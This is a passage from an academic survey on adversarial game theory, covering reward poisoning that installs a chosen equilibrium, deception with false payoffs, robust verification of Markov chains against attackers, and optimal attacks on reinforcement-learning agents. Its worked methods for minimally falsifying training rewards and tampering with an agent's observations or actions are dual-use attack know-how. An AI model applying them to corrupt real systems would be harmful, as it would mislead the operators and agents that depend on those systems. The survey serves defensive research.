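If the attacker knows that its victims will look for a Nash equilibrium, it needs to change much less. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies two-player zero-sum games and target strategies in which neither player randomises. The attacker wants the target to be the only equilibrium, since the victims might otherwise choose another.

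In a zero-sum game, the target is the only equilibrium exactly when it is strict, meaning that each player would do worse by changing only its own action. Strictness is enough because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. If (i, j) and (x, y) are both equilibria, so is (x, j). If (i, j) is strict, i is the only best response to j, so x must be i, and likewise y must be j. The attacker therefore needs to control only how the target compares with the outcomes where one player deviates from it.

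In rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose the attacker wants both players to choose rock, and the records contain one example of each of the five joint actions in which at least one player chooses rock. The first player's recorded reward is −1 for rock against paper and 1 for paper against rock. The attacker changes these to 0.01 and −0.01, so that rock seems to beat paper narrowly. The rewards for rock against scissors already favour rock, so they stay the same. Each altered reward moves by 1.01, for a total change of 2.02. This attack works without records of the other four joint actions, but the dominance attack would need them.

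Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on a penalty-kick game with random rewards. With 100 records of each joint action, it changed the rewards by a total of 99 on average, compared with 198 for the dominance attack. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because the dominance attack changes the two players' rewards separately, whereas one change in the newer attack affects both. In this small game, raising a single average reward by about 1 would satisfy either attack's requirement.

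An uncertain victim again makes the attack harder. Wu and colleagues prove that the attack is possible if ρ is at most (b − ι)/4H and the records cover the necessary joint actions. This condition is stricter than the one for dominance, partly because the first player's reward at the target must be higher than its rewards for deviating and lower than its rewards when the opponent deviates, so the permitted range has to fit two gaps instead of one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a victim with a larger ρ isn't necessarily safe.

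### Targets that randomise

In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023), a designer or attacker changes the rewards of a zero-sum game to make a chosen policy pair the only equilibrium and bring the game's value into a chosen range. The rewards are changed directly, so the players know the new ones exactly. The chosen policies can be random, which is useful because many security policies, such as patrols, rely on unpredictability.

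For example, in matching pennies one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and the value is 0. To raise the first player's value to 0.2 without changing the equilibrium, a designer can reduce its loss from 1 to 0.6 for both kinds of mismatch. The total change is 0.8. This is the least possible because the player's two rewards for heads must average 0.2, and so must its two for tails, which requires raising each pair by 0.4 in total.

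Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable change exists exactly when the two players randomise over equally many actions in each state and the bounded rewards can produce a value in the chosen range. The first condition follows from counting equations. Suppose the first player mixes over k actions and the second over l. The first player's k actions must all earn the same, which restricts the second player's l probabilities. If l were larger than k, there would be too few equations to fix these probabilities, and the second player could change them slightly without disturbing the equilibrium. By the same argument, k cannot be larger than l. Wu and colleagues find a nearly optimal change by solving a convex optimisation problem that permits other equilibria, then perturbing the result slightly to remove them.

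This method doesn't carry over to uncertain victims. The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend on the exact rewards, so plausible games that differ even slightly have different equilibria. A data poisoner therefore can't be sure of making such a victim adopt a particular random patrol.

Even players who know the rewards exactly may deviate, because a player that randomises in a Nash equilibrium is indifferent among the actions it mixes. A strict Nash equilibrium therefore never involves randomisation. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, get around this by letting a mediator recommend actions, as in a correlated equilibrium. Rewards that make such a scheme strict exist exactly when, for each player, any two actions the mediator might recommend imply different probabilities for the others' actions. A traffic light satisfies this condition, because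 a driver with a green light expects the other to stop and a driver with a red light expects the other to go. The condition fails if each driver tosses a separate coin instead, because neither driver's coin gives any information about the other's.

The condition is weaker for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to follow the mediator before receiving a recommendation. If a player may receive several recommendations, only two of them need to imply different probabilities. In both cases, McMahan and colleagues construct suitable rewards directly and use linear programs to find the best ones.

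### Rewards limited to a few values

*The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires every new reward to come from a given finite set, since a reward of 0.01 would look suspicious in a game where every result is −1, 0 or 1. In two-player zero-sum games, a designer can make any non-random target the only equilibrium if and only if the set contains at least three values, because the target reward must lie strictly between two others. In games with arbitrary payoffs, two values are enough, because the designer can make the target dominant by assigning the higher value to each player's target action and the lower value to all its other actions.

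Under this restriction, the reward at the target in rock-paper-scissors must be 0, the middle value, so the attacker must change the reward for rock against paper from −1 to 1 and for paper against rock from 1 to −1. The total change in rewards rises from 2.02 to 4, but every altered reward is now one that occurs in the real game.

The restriction also allows an exact optimum, because the smallest possible lead is now the step to the next permitted value. In a zero-sum game, Han and colleagues' algorithm tries each permitted value for the target reward. It rounds every other reward to the nearest permitted value and, where this violates a required inequality, moves the reward just far enough to satisfy it. For example, suppose the permitted values are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the first player's rewards are 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row. To make the top-left cell the only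 equilibrium, the designer can either raise its reward to 1 or lower the one beneath it to −1, which is a change of 1 in both cases.

Han and colleagues do not prove any hardness result. Their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of players, but only because the payoff table does. For zero-sum Markov games, they give an integer program. Integer programs can take exponential time to solve in general, but writing a problem as one does not show that the problem itself is hard.

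Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, study a related problem in which the designer has no fixed target. They ask whether incentives that change as a game unfolds can improve the designer's own long-run payoff. The two versions of this problem are NP-hard or coNP-hard, so they probably have no polynomial-time algorithm. An attacker with a fixed target policy has an easier task.

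### The same methods in incentive design

Suppose a regulator had a legitimate reason to stop the two operators from sharing reports, such as protecting customers' data. A fine of 1.1 for sharing would produce the same rewards as those in the first poisoned records. Both operators would withhold their reports, and neither would pay the fine.

McMahan and colleagues distinguish two costs, one suited to the attacker and the other to the regulator. The offline cost counts every change to the rewards, which suits an attacker that must falsify records of all the joint actions. The online cost, which suits the regulator, counts a change only as often as players encounter it when they follow the target policy. In the example, the offline cost is 4.4 for one record of each joint action, and the online cost is zero.

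If the regulator announces the fine, the operators correctly predict what sharing would earn them. After data poisoning, they predict this wrongly, so they withhold and earn 0 each, although sharing would still earn them 3 each. The regulator can also announce its target, and McMahan and colleagues point out that agents can then check for themselves that the recommended policy is a strict equilibrium.

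In economics, mechanism design means designing rules that lead self-interested players to a desired outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as reward design seen from the other side and treats a toll as a transfer that moves the equilibrium. Often the designer must work with an existing game, which leaves less freedom than creating a new mechanism. In *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023), an outside principal can only add rewards to the game so that an equilibrium meets the principal's goal. In *Game Implementation*, Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues (2023) study a designer that promises payments so that only desired strategies remain undominated, and minimises the most it might have to pay.

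Newer methods look for good incentives in games with many players. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) uses correlated and coarse correlated equilibria because its method requires the set of equilibria to be a convex polytope, a shape defined by linear constraints, which Nash equilibria generally don't form. As with the poisoning attacks, the calculation doesn't depend on whether the designer's goal is good for the players.

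## Theory of defence against false payoffs

Inception attacks and reward poisoning both succeed because the victim mistakes false payoffs for true ones. A cautious victim could allow for false payoffs by planning for the most damaging lie. In some games, however, this caution does not change the victim's behaviour.

### Planning for the worst lie

*A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025) studies one-step zero-sum games in which only one player, the deceiver, knows the true payoffs. The deceiver announces a payoff matrix and the victim chooses a strategy based on it, but the true matrix determines what both players receive. "Honey-X" refers to honeypots, which are decoy servers that lure intruders, and to similar tricks, so the deceiver is usually the defender of a network and the victim is an intruder.

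Suppose an intruder can attack server A or server B, and the defender can monitor only one of them. The intruder earns 1 from an unmonitored server and 0 from a monitored one. If it knew this, it would attack each server with equal probability and earn 0.5 on average. But the defender plants a forged report that monitoring doesn't work on server A. The intruder now believes that it faces these payoffs:

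| | Intruder attacks A | Intruder attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender monitors B** | 1 | 0 |
| **Defender monitors A** | 1 (really 0) | 1 |

An intruder who trusts the false payoffs attacks A and expects a payoff of 1, but the defender monitors A, so the intruder gets 0. Playing a security strategy does not protect the intruder, because the intruder computes it from the false payoffs, and under those payoffs the security strategy is to attack A.

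Now suppose the intruder suspects a lie but knows that it has a limit. For each of the intruder's actions, the absolute values of the deceiver's changes to the payoffs add up to at most a budget Δ. Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that an intruder who plans for the worst lie within this budget has the same optimal strategies as one who trusts the announcement.

The proof is short. Let G′ be the announced matrix, D the deceiver's changes and y the victim's probabilities over its own actions. No lie can cost the victim more than Δ, because the changes for each of its actions add up to at most Δ and the probabilities in y add up to 1. The deceiver can always inflict this full loss. It takes the single action against which y earns the least according to G′, and spends the whole budget for every victim action on overstating the payoffs in that row. The victim's guarantee is therefore

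min over x and D of xᵀ(G′ − D)y = minᵢ (G′y)ᵢ − Δ

where x is the deceiver's strategy. The loss Δ is the same for every y, so the strategy that is best without it is also best with it. As with a uniform margin of error in a robust game, the penalty is constant and changes only what the victim expects. The published proof treats the row-sum norm as the dual of the column-sum norm. That is wrong for matrices in general, but the two give the same value for the products xyᵀ that occur here.

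With Δ = 1, always attacking A guarantees the intruder 1 − 1 = 0, while attacking each server equally often guarantees only 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The suspicious intruder therefore also attacks A and gets 0.

### How the deceiver chooses its lie

The deceiver can predict the victim's response to any announcement, so it solves a problem with two levels:

choose x, D and y to minimise xᵀGy, where y is a security strategy for G + D

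Here G is the true matrix. The constraint on y is itself an optimisation problem. The formula follows the usual Stackelberg convention that a victim with several security strategies picks the one the deceiver prefers. Linear-programming duality turns the inner problem into ordinary inequalities, but these contain products of D and other unknowns. The resulting program is not convex, and solving it exactly can take time exponential in the size of the game.

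The best lie can be smaller than the forged report. With a budget of 0.6, for example, the defender can announce that when it monitors A, attacking A still earns 0.6 and attacking B earns only 0.4. Always attacking A then seems to guarantee 0.6, more than any other strategy, so the intruder attacks A and again gets 0.

Gould and Vamvoudakis also give a faster method, which considers only the lies that make the game look as good as possible for the victim. It first finds the highest payoff that the deceiver can make the victim expect. Any strategy that reaches this payoff under some permitted lie must be a security strategy for that lie, since a better one would raise the maximum. The method therefore avoids the inner optimisation problem and needs only a small number of linear programs. In the example, it finds a lie that adds 0.6 to both payoffs in the row where the defender monitors A.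 The intruder then attacks A with probability 0.8, expects 0.8 and gets 0.2. This lie harms the intruder, but it is not the worst permitted lie.

Tests on 100 random games with five actions per player gave the same ranking. Both methods helped the deceiver more as its budget grew. The exact method helped it more than the faster one did, but the exact method's computing time rose steeply with the number of actions. The simulated victims always followed the security strategy for the announced game, so the tests measure what a deceiver gains from a victim it can predict perfectly. A deceiver that assumes nothing about the victim cannot guarantee itself more by lying. The victim might happen to play the equilibrium strategy of the true game, so the deceiver's best guarantee comes from playing its own part of that equilibrium.

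### When suspicion changes behaviour

The theorem requires the same budget for each of the victim's actions. Gould and Vamvoudakis do not consider unequal budgets, but one can extend their argument. Let Δⱼ be the budget for falsifying the payoffs of the victim's action j. The worst lie now overstates each action's payoff by its own Δⱼ, so the victim maximises

minᵢ (G′y)ᵢ − Σⱼ Δⱼyⱼ

The penalty is the average budget, weighted by how often the victim uses each action, so it favours actions whose payoffs are harder to falsify.

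Suppose the announced payoffs are 1 for attacking an unmonitored server and 0 for attacking a monitored one. The intruder has verified the payoffs for A, so the budget there is 0, but those for B could be off by up to 1.5. Attacking each server equally often guarantees 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, while always attacking A guarantees 0. A suspicious intruder therefore always attacks A, whereas a trusting one would randomise. The suspicious intruder's strategy changes abruptly when the budget for B passes 1, below which it still attacks both servers equally often. Only the difference between the budgets affects its strategy, since raising both by the same amount lowers every guarantee equally.

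If a single budget Δ instead covers the whole matrix, the deceiver does the most damage by spending all of it on the action that the victim uses most, so the penalty is Δ times the largest probability in y. After the forged report, with a total budget of 2, always attacking A guarantees −1 and attacking both servers equally often guarantees −0.5, so an intruder who suspects deception now randomises.

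Suspicion is most useful when the victim knows which statement might be false. Suppose the intruder doubts only the payoff for attacking A while the defender monitors A, and this payoff could be anything from 0 to 1. Attacking each server equally often then guarantees the intruder 0.5, which is as much as it could guarantee if it knew the true payoff, so the forged report gains the defender nothing. Gould and Vamvoudakis remark that no announcement gives the victim useful insight into the true payoffs. This is true if the victim knows only the common budget, but a victim who can check some payoffs independently, or who understands why the deceiver made the announcement, may do better.

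### Ignoring the claims

The table compares four alternatives to planning for the worst lie.

| Defence | What the victim must know | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all claims and play a security strategy | Its own true payoffs and everything the opponent can do | The extra gain from predicting the opponent correctly |
| Treat the lie as part of a Bayesian game | The possible truths, the deceiver's payoffs under each, and how likely each is | Its guarantee, if the probabilities are wrong |
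| Revise conjectures from observation | A list of candidate models that includes a good one | Payoff while it learns, and possibly for ever if every candidate is wrong |
| Copy the opponent | That the game is symmetric, and what the opponent has done | Any substantial average gain |

In the two-router game from the introduction, the security strategy earns the operator 2 whatever the attacker does. An operator who correctly expects the attacker to strike router 1 nine times in ten can earn 2.8 by using router 2, while one who is deceived about the attacker's payoffs earns 0. The security strategy earns 0.8 less in the first case and 2 more in the second.

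This defence works against an inception attack but fails against the forged report and against poisoned rewards, where the victim's own payoffs are false. It also fails if the attacker has an action that the victim doesn't know about.

### Reasoning about the deceiver's motives

In the Bayesian approach, the deceiver knows the truth and the victim doesn't, so the victim considers what the deceiver would do in each case. Suppose the defender would plant the same report whether or not monitoring on A worked, so the report carries no information. Let q be the prior probability that the monitoring is broken. If it is broken, monitoring A is useless and the defender monitors B. If it works and the intruder is sure to attack A, the defender monitors A. Always attacking A therefore earns the intruder q on average. Attacking each server equally often earns 0.5 in either case, so the intruder should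 act on the report only if q is above one half. An intruder who wrongly thinks q is 0.9 will attack A and get nothing if the monitoring works.

Deception over many steps is harder to analyse, because the victim's beliefs depend on the deceiver's strategy, which depends on how it will affect those beliefs. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* solves such a game on a four-by-four grid. An intruder moves towards one of two assets, only one of which is real. Only the defender knows which, and at each step it allocates one unit of resources to either asset. The defender earns 1 for each unit it gives the real asset before the intruder arrives at either one, and loses 25 if the intruder reaches the real one. The intruder tries to minimise the defender's payoff.

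The prior probability that asset 0 is real is 0.2. If it is, the defender's first unit goes there with probability 0.71, and if it isn't, with probability 0.16. An intruder who sees the first unit go to asset 0 updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

0.2 × 0.71 / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) ≈ 0.53

In the course of play the paper examines, the defender then keeps allocating to asset 0 regardless of which asset is real, so the intruder learns nothing more before it has to choose a direction. At a belief of 0.53, the defender would get about −9.6 on average whichever asset the intruder headed for, so the intruder has no reason to prefer one. When asset 0 is real, the defender sometimes wastes its first unit on the decoy to create this doubt.

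A linear program finds the equilibrium. Multiplying beliefs by strategy probabilities would make the constraints nonlinear, so the program treats each product as a single unknown. At the first step, one such product is 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.142, the probability that asset 0 is real and receives the first unit. Once the program is solved, dividing this by the prior of 0.2 recovers the strategy probability of 0.71. But the program needs separate unknowns for every history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

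In equilibrium the defender gets −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the intruder knew which asset was real, so secrecy and deception together reduce its loss by 19%. If the intruder ignored every allocation and headed straight for the asset that was initially more likely to be real, the defender could get at most −16. The intruder therefore gains only 0.68 by interpreting the allocations correctly, because the defender chooses them to reveal so little.

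### Learning from what happens

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for defenders whose model of the attacker or the network may be wrong. It uses the malware NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, as a motivating example. Security researchers at first took NotPetya for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion. This mistake delayed effective responses, because the malware's purpose was destruction.

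In their method, each player starts with a list of candidate models and a probability for each. At every step, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, draws one model at random according to them, and plans a few steps ahead as if that model were true. The true model may be missing from the list, unlike in a Bayesian game with a common prior.

To measure how badly a candidate m fits, Hammar and colleagues use the average

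K(m) = E[ln(P(o | truth) / P(o | m))]

where o is an observation and the average is over observations that the true model generates. K is zero if m predicts the observations as well as the truth does, and positive otherwise. They prove that once the true model stops changing, a player's beliefs concentrate on the candidates with the smallest K.

Play may then settle into a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) introduced. Each player's strategy is optimal given that player's beliefs, and each player believes only in the candidates that best fit what it observes when everyone plays this way. A Nash equilibrium also requires the beliefs to be correct. Hammar and colleagues' version limits how far ahead the players plan and requires the long-run distribution of the defender's beliefs about the network's state to be stable. They show that their method can converge only to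 such an equilibrium, but some games have no stable distribution and therefore no such equilibrium.

The best-fitting model can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose that in the two-router game, 45% of attackers are thieves, who always strike router 1, and the rest are saboteurs, who always strike router 2. The operator considers only two possible shares of thieves, 20% and 60%. K is about 0.16 for 20% and 0.05 for 60%, so as data accumulates the operator becomes certain of 60%, which is wrong, and uses router 2. It earns 1.9 on average, whereas router 1 would have earned 2.2 and the security strategy 2.

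Hammar and colleagues tested their method in simulations based on a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers. In the first two tests, the defender's list of candidates included the truth. Its beliefs took 5 steps to settle on whether the attacker planned one step ahead or two, and 18 steps to settle on whether the network had 12 clients or 9. When the number of clients changed at every step, the beliefs never settled. Another test left the truth off the list: an attack's true probability of success was 1, but the candidates ranged from 0 to 0.8. The defender's beliefs concentrated on the best-fitting candidates, as the theorem predicts.

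The method took about 7 minutes to converge when given two candidates for how far ahead the attacker plans, and 137 minutes when given eight. Two established methods for finding Nash equilibria needed about 919 and 4,800 minutes, though they solve a different problem.

The researchers also compared their method with Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system, on the virtual network. Snort can block all traffic that raises high-priority alerts, which spares most legitimate clients, or all traffic that raises medium-priority alerts, which stops more attacks. The learning method roughly matched the better setting on each measure, and it adapted when the pattern of alerts changed halfway through. The attacker in this test attacked at every step and disguised its IP address, but it followed a fixed strategy that did not adapt to the learner.

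An attacker who knows how the defender learns could do much more damage. In the guessing game of Ahmadi and colleagues, a learner that trusted past frequencies kept losing to a deceiver who alternated between two actions. A better learning rule is part of the remedy. Many researchers favour no-regret rules, which in the long run earn nearly as much per round as the best fixed action would have. However, Ahmadi and colleagues cite evidence that some common no-regret rules still let a deceiver earn more than it could by announcing its strategy, at least in some games where the learner has more than two actions. They also cite work that characterises the learning rules that never allow this.

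### Copying the opponent

A victim that uses no information about payoffs can't be deceived about them. Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2010) showed that in a repeated symmetric zero-sum game, a player can avoid losing on average without seeing any payoffs, even against an opponent who knows the whole game. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) extends this result to Markov games in which the player doesn't know the transition probabilities either.

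In a symmetric zero-sum game, swapping the two players' actions reverses the payoffs, so if rock loses 1 against paper, paper wins 1 against rock. The learner keeps an imaginary payoff table with the same symmetry, initially all zeros, and in each round plays a security strategy for that table. Whenever it plays action a and the opponent plays a different action b, the learner slightly lowers the imaginary payoff of a against b and raises that of b against a by the same amount. This makes b look better than a, so the learner shifts towards the opponent's action. Over time, the learner's total payoff from playing a against b nearly cancels its total from playing b against a, whatever the true payoffs are.

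The proof compares the imaginary table with the true one. The learner never loses on average under the imaginary payoffs, because a security strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game guarantees at least 0. The updates are a form of gradient descent, so the total imaginary payoff is at most slightly above what any fixed symmetric table would have given for the same actions. The true table is one of these, so the learner's true total can't be far below 0. The true table with its signs reversed is another, so the true total can't be far above 0 either.

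Over T episodes of H steps, with n actions and |S| states, the expected size of the learner's total gain or loss grows no faster than n√(T|S|H). Ablin and Cohen prove that no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. In a one-step game with three actions, such as rock-paper-scissors, their explicit formula gives a bound of 90 after 1,800 rounds, or 0.05 per round.

In a Markov game, each state needs symmetric payoffs, but the transitions can be arbitrary. Ablin and Cohen also considered games that are symmetric only in their total payoffs, and found that moving payoffs between steps can convert them into games with symmetric payoffs in every state.

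To get this protection, the learner gives up any substantial average gain, even against an incompetent opponent. In symmetric games that aren't zero-sum, the method guarantees only that the learner's average payoff stays close to the opponent's. Two players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma meet this standard, although both would do better by cooperating. The learner must also be able to see and copy every action of its opponent. Ablin and Cohen give the example of a new firm, which can often do this with an established competitor's advertising. A network defender usually can't, because an intruder has different actions available and tries to hide the ones it takes.

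## Security calculations on specified system models

A defender who has a model of the system and a list of what an intruder could change can calculate the most harm the intruder could do, even without seeing the intruder's moves.

### From a threat model to an uncertainty set

In robust planning, the uncertainty set usually comes from data. Grand-Clément describes it as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the records, such as those close to the observed frequencies. Such a set usually shrinks as records accumulate. A set that represents an attacker has to come instead from a threat model, which describes what the attacker can do. More records of normal operation don't reduce an attacker's access, and they don't show attacks that nobody has tried.

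*Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) represents threat models as sets of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a decision process without choices, so each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. Examples include a protocol that follows fixed rules and an agent whose policy never changes.

The analyst first lists the vulnerable transitions, which can be individual transitions or, if the attacker has taken over part of the system, all the transitions out of a state there. A budget ε then limits how much the attacker can change their probabilities. In the case studies, no probability may change by more than ε. The budget can represent physical limits or the attacker's wish to stay hidden, since an attacker who blocked 90% of messages would soon alert an administrator. Finally, the analyst decides whether the attacker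 can create transitions. A structure-preserving attacker can change only transitions that already have a positive probability.

Oakley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a protocol in which two senders whose messages collide wait for a random time and try again. A structure-preserving attacker who controls a sender can make it wait longer. An attacker who controls a receiver and can create transitions can acknowledge a message that never arrived, so the sender moves on and the message is lost.

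The worst case over the chosen set bounds the damage from any attacker whose changes stay within that set, but an attacker with an option the analyst left out could do more damage.

### The worst attack on a Markov chain

Let p(C) be the probability that a chain C does what its designer requires, such as delivering a message within 20 steps. The chain is adversarially robust for a set 𝒫 and a tolerance δ if

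p(C′) ≥ p(C) − δ for every C′ in 𝒫

Oakley and colleagues pose three problems. Verification checks whether a chain meets this definition for a given δ. Maximal δ synthesis finds the largest loss that the attacker can cause, which is the smallest δ for which the chain is robust. Worst-case attack synthesis finds the changes that cause this loss. A method for finding the worst attack solves all three problems, because an analyst can calculate the loss from that attack and compare it with any given δ.

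Their introductory example is a four-state chain with a budget of 0.1. The system should reach state 3 within ten steps without entering state 2. To keep the numbers simple, suppose state 0 always leads to state 1, and state 1 leads to state 3 or back to state 0 with equal probability. Nothing leads to state 2. The system gets five attempts in ten steps, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.969. The table shows the worst attack under each of the four threat models that Oakley and colleagues define.

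| What the attacker can change | Worst attack | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Existing transitions out of state 1 | Lower 1→3 to 0.4 and raise 1→0 to 0.6 | 0.922 |
| Any transition out of state 1 | Lower 1→3 to 0.4 and create 1→2 with probability 0.1 | 0.775 |
| Existing transitions among states 0, 1 and 2 | None | 0.969 |
| Any transition among states 0, 1 and 2 | Create 0→2 and 1→2 with probability 0.1 each | 0.699 |

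An attacker that controls state 1 causes about four times as much damage if it can create transitions, a loss of 0.194 instead of 0.047. Making an attempt less likely to succeed does limited harm because the system can try again, but the system never recovers from entering state 2. In the third row, the attacker is allowed to change only one existing transition out of each of states 0 and 1. It can't change either one, because the probabilities out of each state must add up to 1.

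In larger chains, the worst attack is harder to find. The probability of success is a linear function of the changes if the requirement concerns only the next step, but in general the function isn't convex. Oakley and colleagues use a standard optimisation algorithm that improves an attack over many iterations. To get the probability of success at each iteration, they either compute it directly with the program PRISM or use a formula derived in advance with the program PARAM. On a grid with 25 states and 5 vulnerable transitions, the formula was faster, at 0.13 seconds against 0.35, but with 10 vulnerable transitions it was slower, at 125 seconds against 2.4. Direct computation handled 225 states and 20 vulnerable transitions in 290 seconds.

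Step-by-step optimisation can stop at an attack that no small adjustment improves, even if a very different attack does more damage. The damage it finds is a lower bound on the worst case, but a defender needs an upper bound. One way to get one is to let the attacker choose new changes at every step, within the same limits. The worst case can then be computed by working backwards, because the limits in one state don't depend on the changes in another. An attacker limited to one fixed set of changes can't do more damage than this. In the four-state example, both kinds of attacker do the same damage, because the same changes are the worst at every step.

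### Which components matter most

Zeroconf is a protocol that lets a computer joining a network choose its own address. Oakley and colleagues model a new computer that picks one of 65,024 addresses at random when 50,000 are already taken, so its first choice is already in use 77% of the time. The computer waits ten time steps for a warning and picks again if one arrives. It is supposed to get a unique address within 30 steps, but the attacker suppresses warnings.

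Attacking the first five waiting steps did more damage than attacking the last five, and attacking all ten did the most. If every waiting step is equally likely to bring a warning, the difference between the early and late attacks comes from delay. Suppressing early or late warnings then leaves the same share of collisions undetected, but suppressing early ones also makes the newcomer wait longer before it tries another address.

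The largest losses occurred in grid worlds, in which a simulated robot moves between cells and sometimes goes in an unintended direction. On a five-by-five grid, the robot had 200 steps to reach a goal. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 who controlled five of the 25 states and could create transitions reduced the probability of success from above 95% to nearly zero. A structure-preserving attacker who controlled three states could reduce it only to 85%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of creating transitions because the second attacker controlled fewer states, but Oakley and colleagues found that attackers who could create transitions did more damage throughout their grid experiments.

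Attacking a three-by-three grid one state at a time showed which components were critical. The central state and a state near a hazard were important whether or not the attacker could create transitions, while the starting state was important only if the attacker could. A related attack on three states at once made a previously unreachable hazard reachable. A defender who protected only the states with existing routes into danger would miss these weaknesses. Attacking the goal or a hazard achieved nothing, because a robot that arrives there has already succeeded or failed.

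### Checking games and strategies

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extend this kind of calculation to Markov games in which each transition probability lies in a known interval. In a zero-sum game, they assume the probabilities that most favor the opponent, so there is a single worst case for the player whose strategy the analyst is checking. This differs from a robust Nash equilibrium in which each player considers the probabilities that are worst for itself. They added their method to the program PRISM-games, where it took about as long on zero-sum games with intervals as on games with known probabilities.

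To keep the computation tractable, He and Parker require each transition to be either possible in all the models or impossible in all of them. This requirement suits estimation errors but excludes an attacker who creates transitions. In the four-state example, it would allow the attack that leaves a success probability of 0.922 but not the one that leaves 0.775.

Efficient algorithms also exist for choosing a policy when an attacker can change each probability by a bounded amount. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that policy iteration, a standard method, solves such problems in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed and the uncertainty is rectangular.

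If a defender knows how much damage it can tolerate but not how strong the attacker is, it needs to find the largest attack budget its strategy can withstand. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves upper bounds on the difficulty of checking strategies with limited memory against a given perturbation, but leaves finding the largest tolerable perturbation to future work. That perturbation is easy to find for the four-state chain. If the attacker can change only existing transitions out of state 1, the probability of success is 1 − (0.5 + ε)⁵, which stays above 0.9 as long as ε is below about 0.13.

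### Capping the damage instead of planning for it

A planner who always prepares for an attack performs worse than necessary when there is none. Venkatesh, Dave and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Control with Distributionally Robust Constraints for Cyber-Physical Systems Vulnerable to Attacks*, study physical systems under computer control, such as connected vehicles. The controller doesn't know whether an attacker is present. It solves

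minimise the expected cost under the nominal model, subject to (maximum expected damage over all models in 𝒫) ≤ ℓ

Here ℓ is the most damage the controller will accept. Damage and cost can be different quantities. For example, the cost might be travel time and the damage the number of collisions.

This approach is less cautious than full robustness because the controller uses the worst case only to rule out policies, then chooses the remaining policy that works best in normal operation. In the introduction, the fully robust operator chose the slow router, which is always worth 30, over the fast one, which is worth 31.5 under the nominal model and 27.6 in the worst case. An operator that requires a worst-case value of at least 27 would choose the fast router and get 1.5 more when nobody attacks. If it required at least 29, it would choose the slow router, as the fully robust operator did.

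Over several steps, the controller must keep track of how much damage it can still accept. Suppose the allowance is 2.5 and the current step uses 1. The controller then sets an allowance for each possible next state so that the average under the worst model is at most 1.5. If two next states each have probability 0.5 in every model, it could allow 2 in one and 1 in the other. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that working backwards finds the optimal policy if the remaining allowance is part of the state. They also compute the smallest allowance that can be met from each state, so the controller never sets a limit that it can't meet.

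The test used a four-by-four grid with a target and a trap. The robot normally moves as intended with probability 0.8, but an attack can reduce this probability to 0.7 or make the robot slip mostly in one direction. The table shows the number of trap visits in 5,000 simulations from each of two starting cells.

| Models used for the damage limit | First start | Second start |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 764 | 363 |
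| Attacks on the robot's movement | 497 | 250 |
| Every possible distribution | 35 | 10 |

The controller that allowed for the specified attacks reached the target about as quickly as the nominal one and visited the trap about a third less often. The controller that allowed for every distribution nearly eliminated the visits but slowed the robot down. The simulations drew transition probabilities at random from the attack set, so a deliberate attacker could cause more visits.

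### The best attack on a fixed agent

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who interferes while the victim agent is acting, rather than one who corrupts its training data. At each step, the attacker can change the environment's state, then the victim's observation, then the action that reaches the environment, and finally the victim's reward. The attacker chooses each change from a set of options that are physically possible and unlikely to arouse suspicion.

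If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker again faces a Markov decision process, here with four moves per original step. Its state records what has happened since the step began, and its actions are the permitted changes. The attacker's reward can be the negative of the victim's, or 1 whenever the victim takes an action that the attacker wants. The discount factor becomes γ^(1/4), so that four moves discount later rewards as much as one original step did.

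If there are finitely many possible rewards, or the attacker can't change them, the new process is only polynomially larger than the original, so the attacker can compute its best attack in polynomial time. If the attacker doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy, it can learn an attack with ordinary reinforcement learning by interfering repeatedly. Giving the victim a memory doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can include the memory in the state.

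### Defending against the best attack

McMahan and colleagues point out that if the victim trains against a known attack, the attacker might have lied about its method to lure the victim into a worse policy. They therefore model the defence as a Stackelberg game with the victim as the leader. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the victim prepares for the one that harms it most.

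When the attacker can't falsify observations and the victim sees the whole state, the players take turns with full information. For an attacker who wants only to harm the victim and can change only its actions, the victim works backwards using

V(s) = max over a of min over a′ in B(s, a) of [r(s, a′) + E V(s′)]

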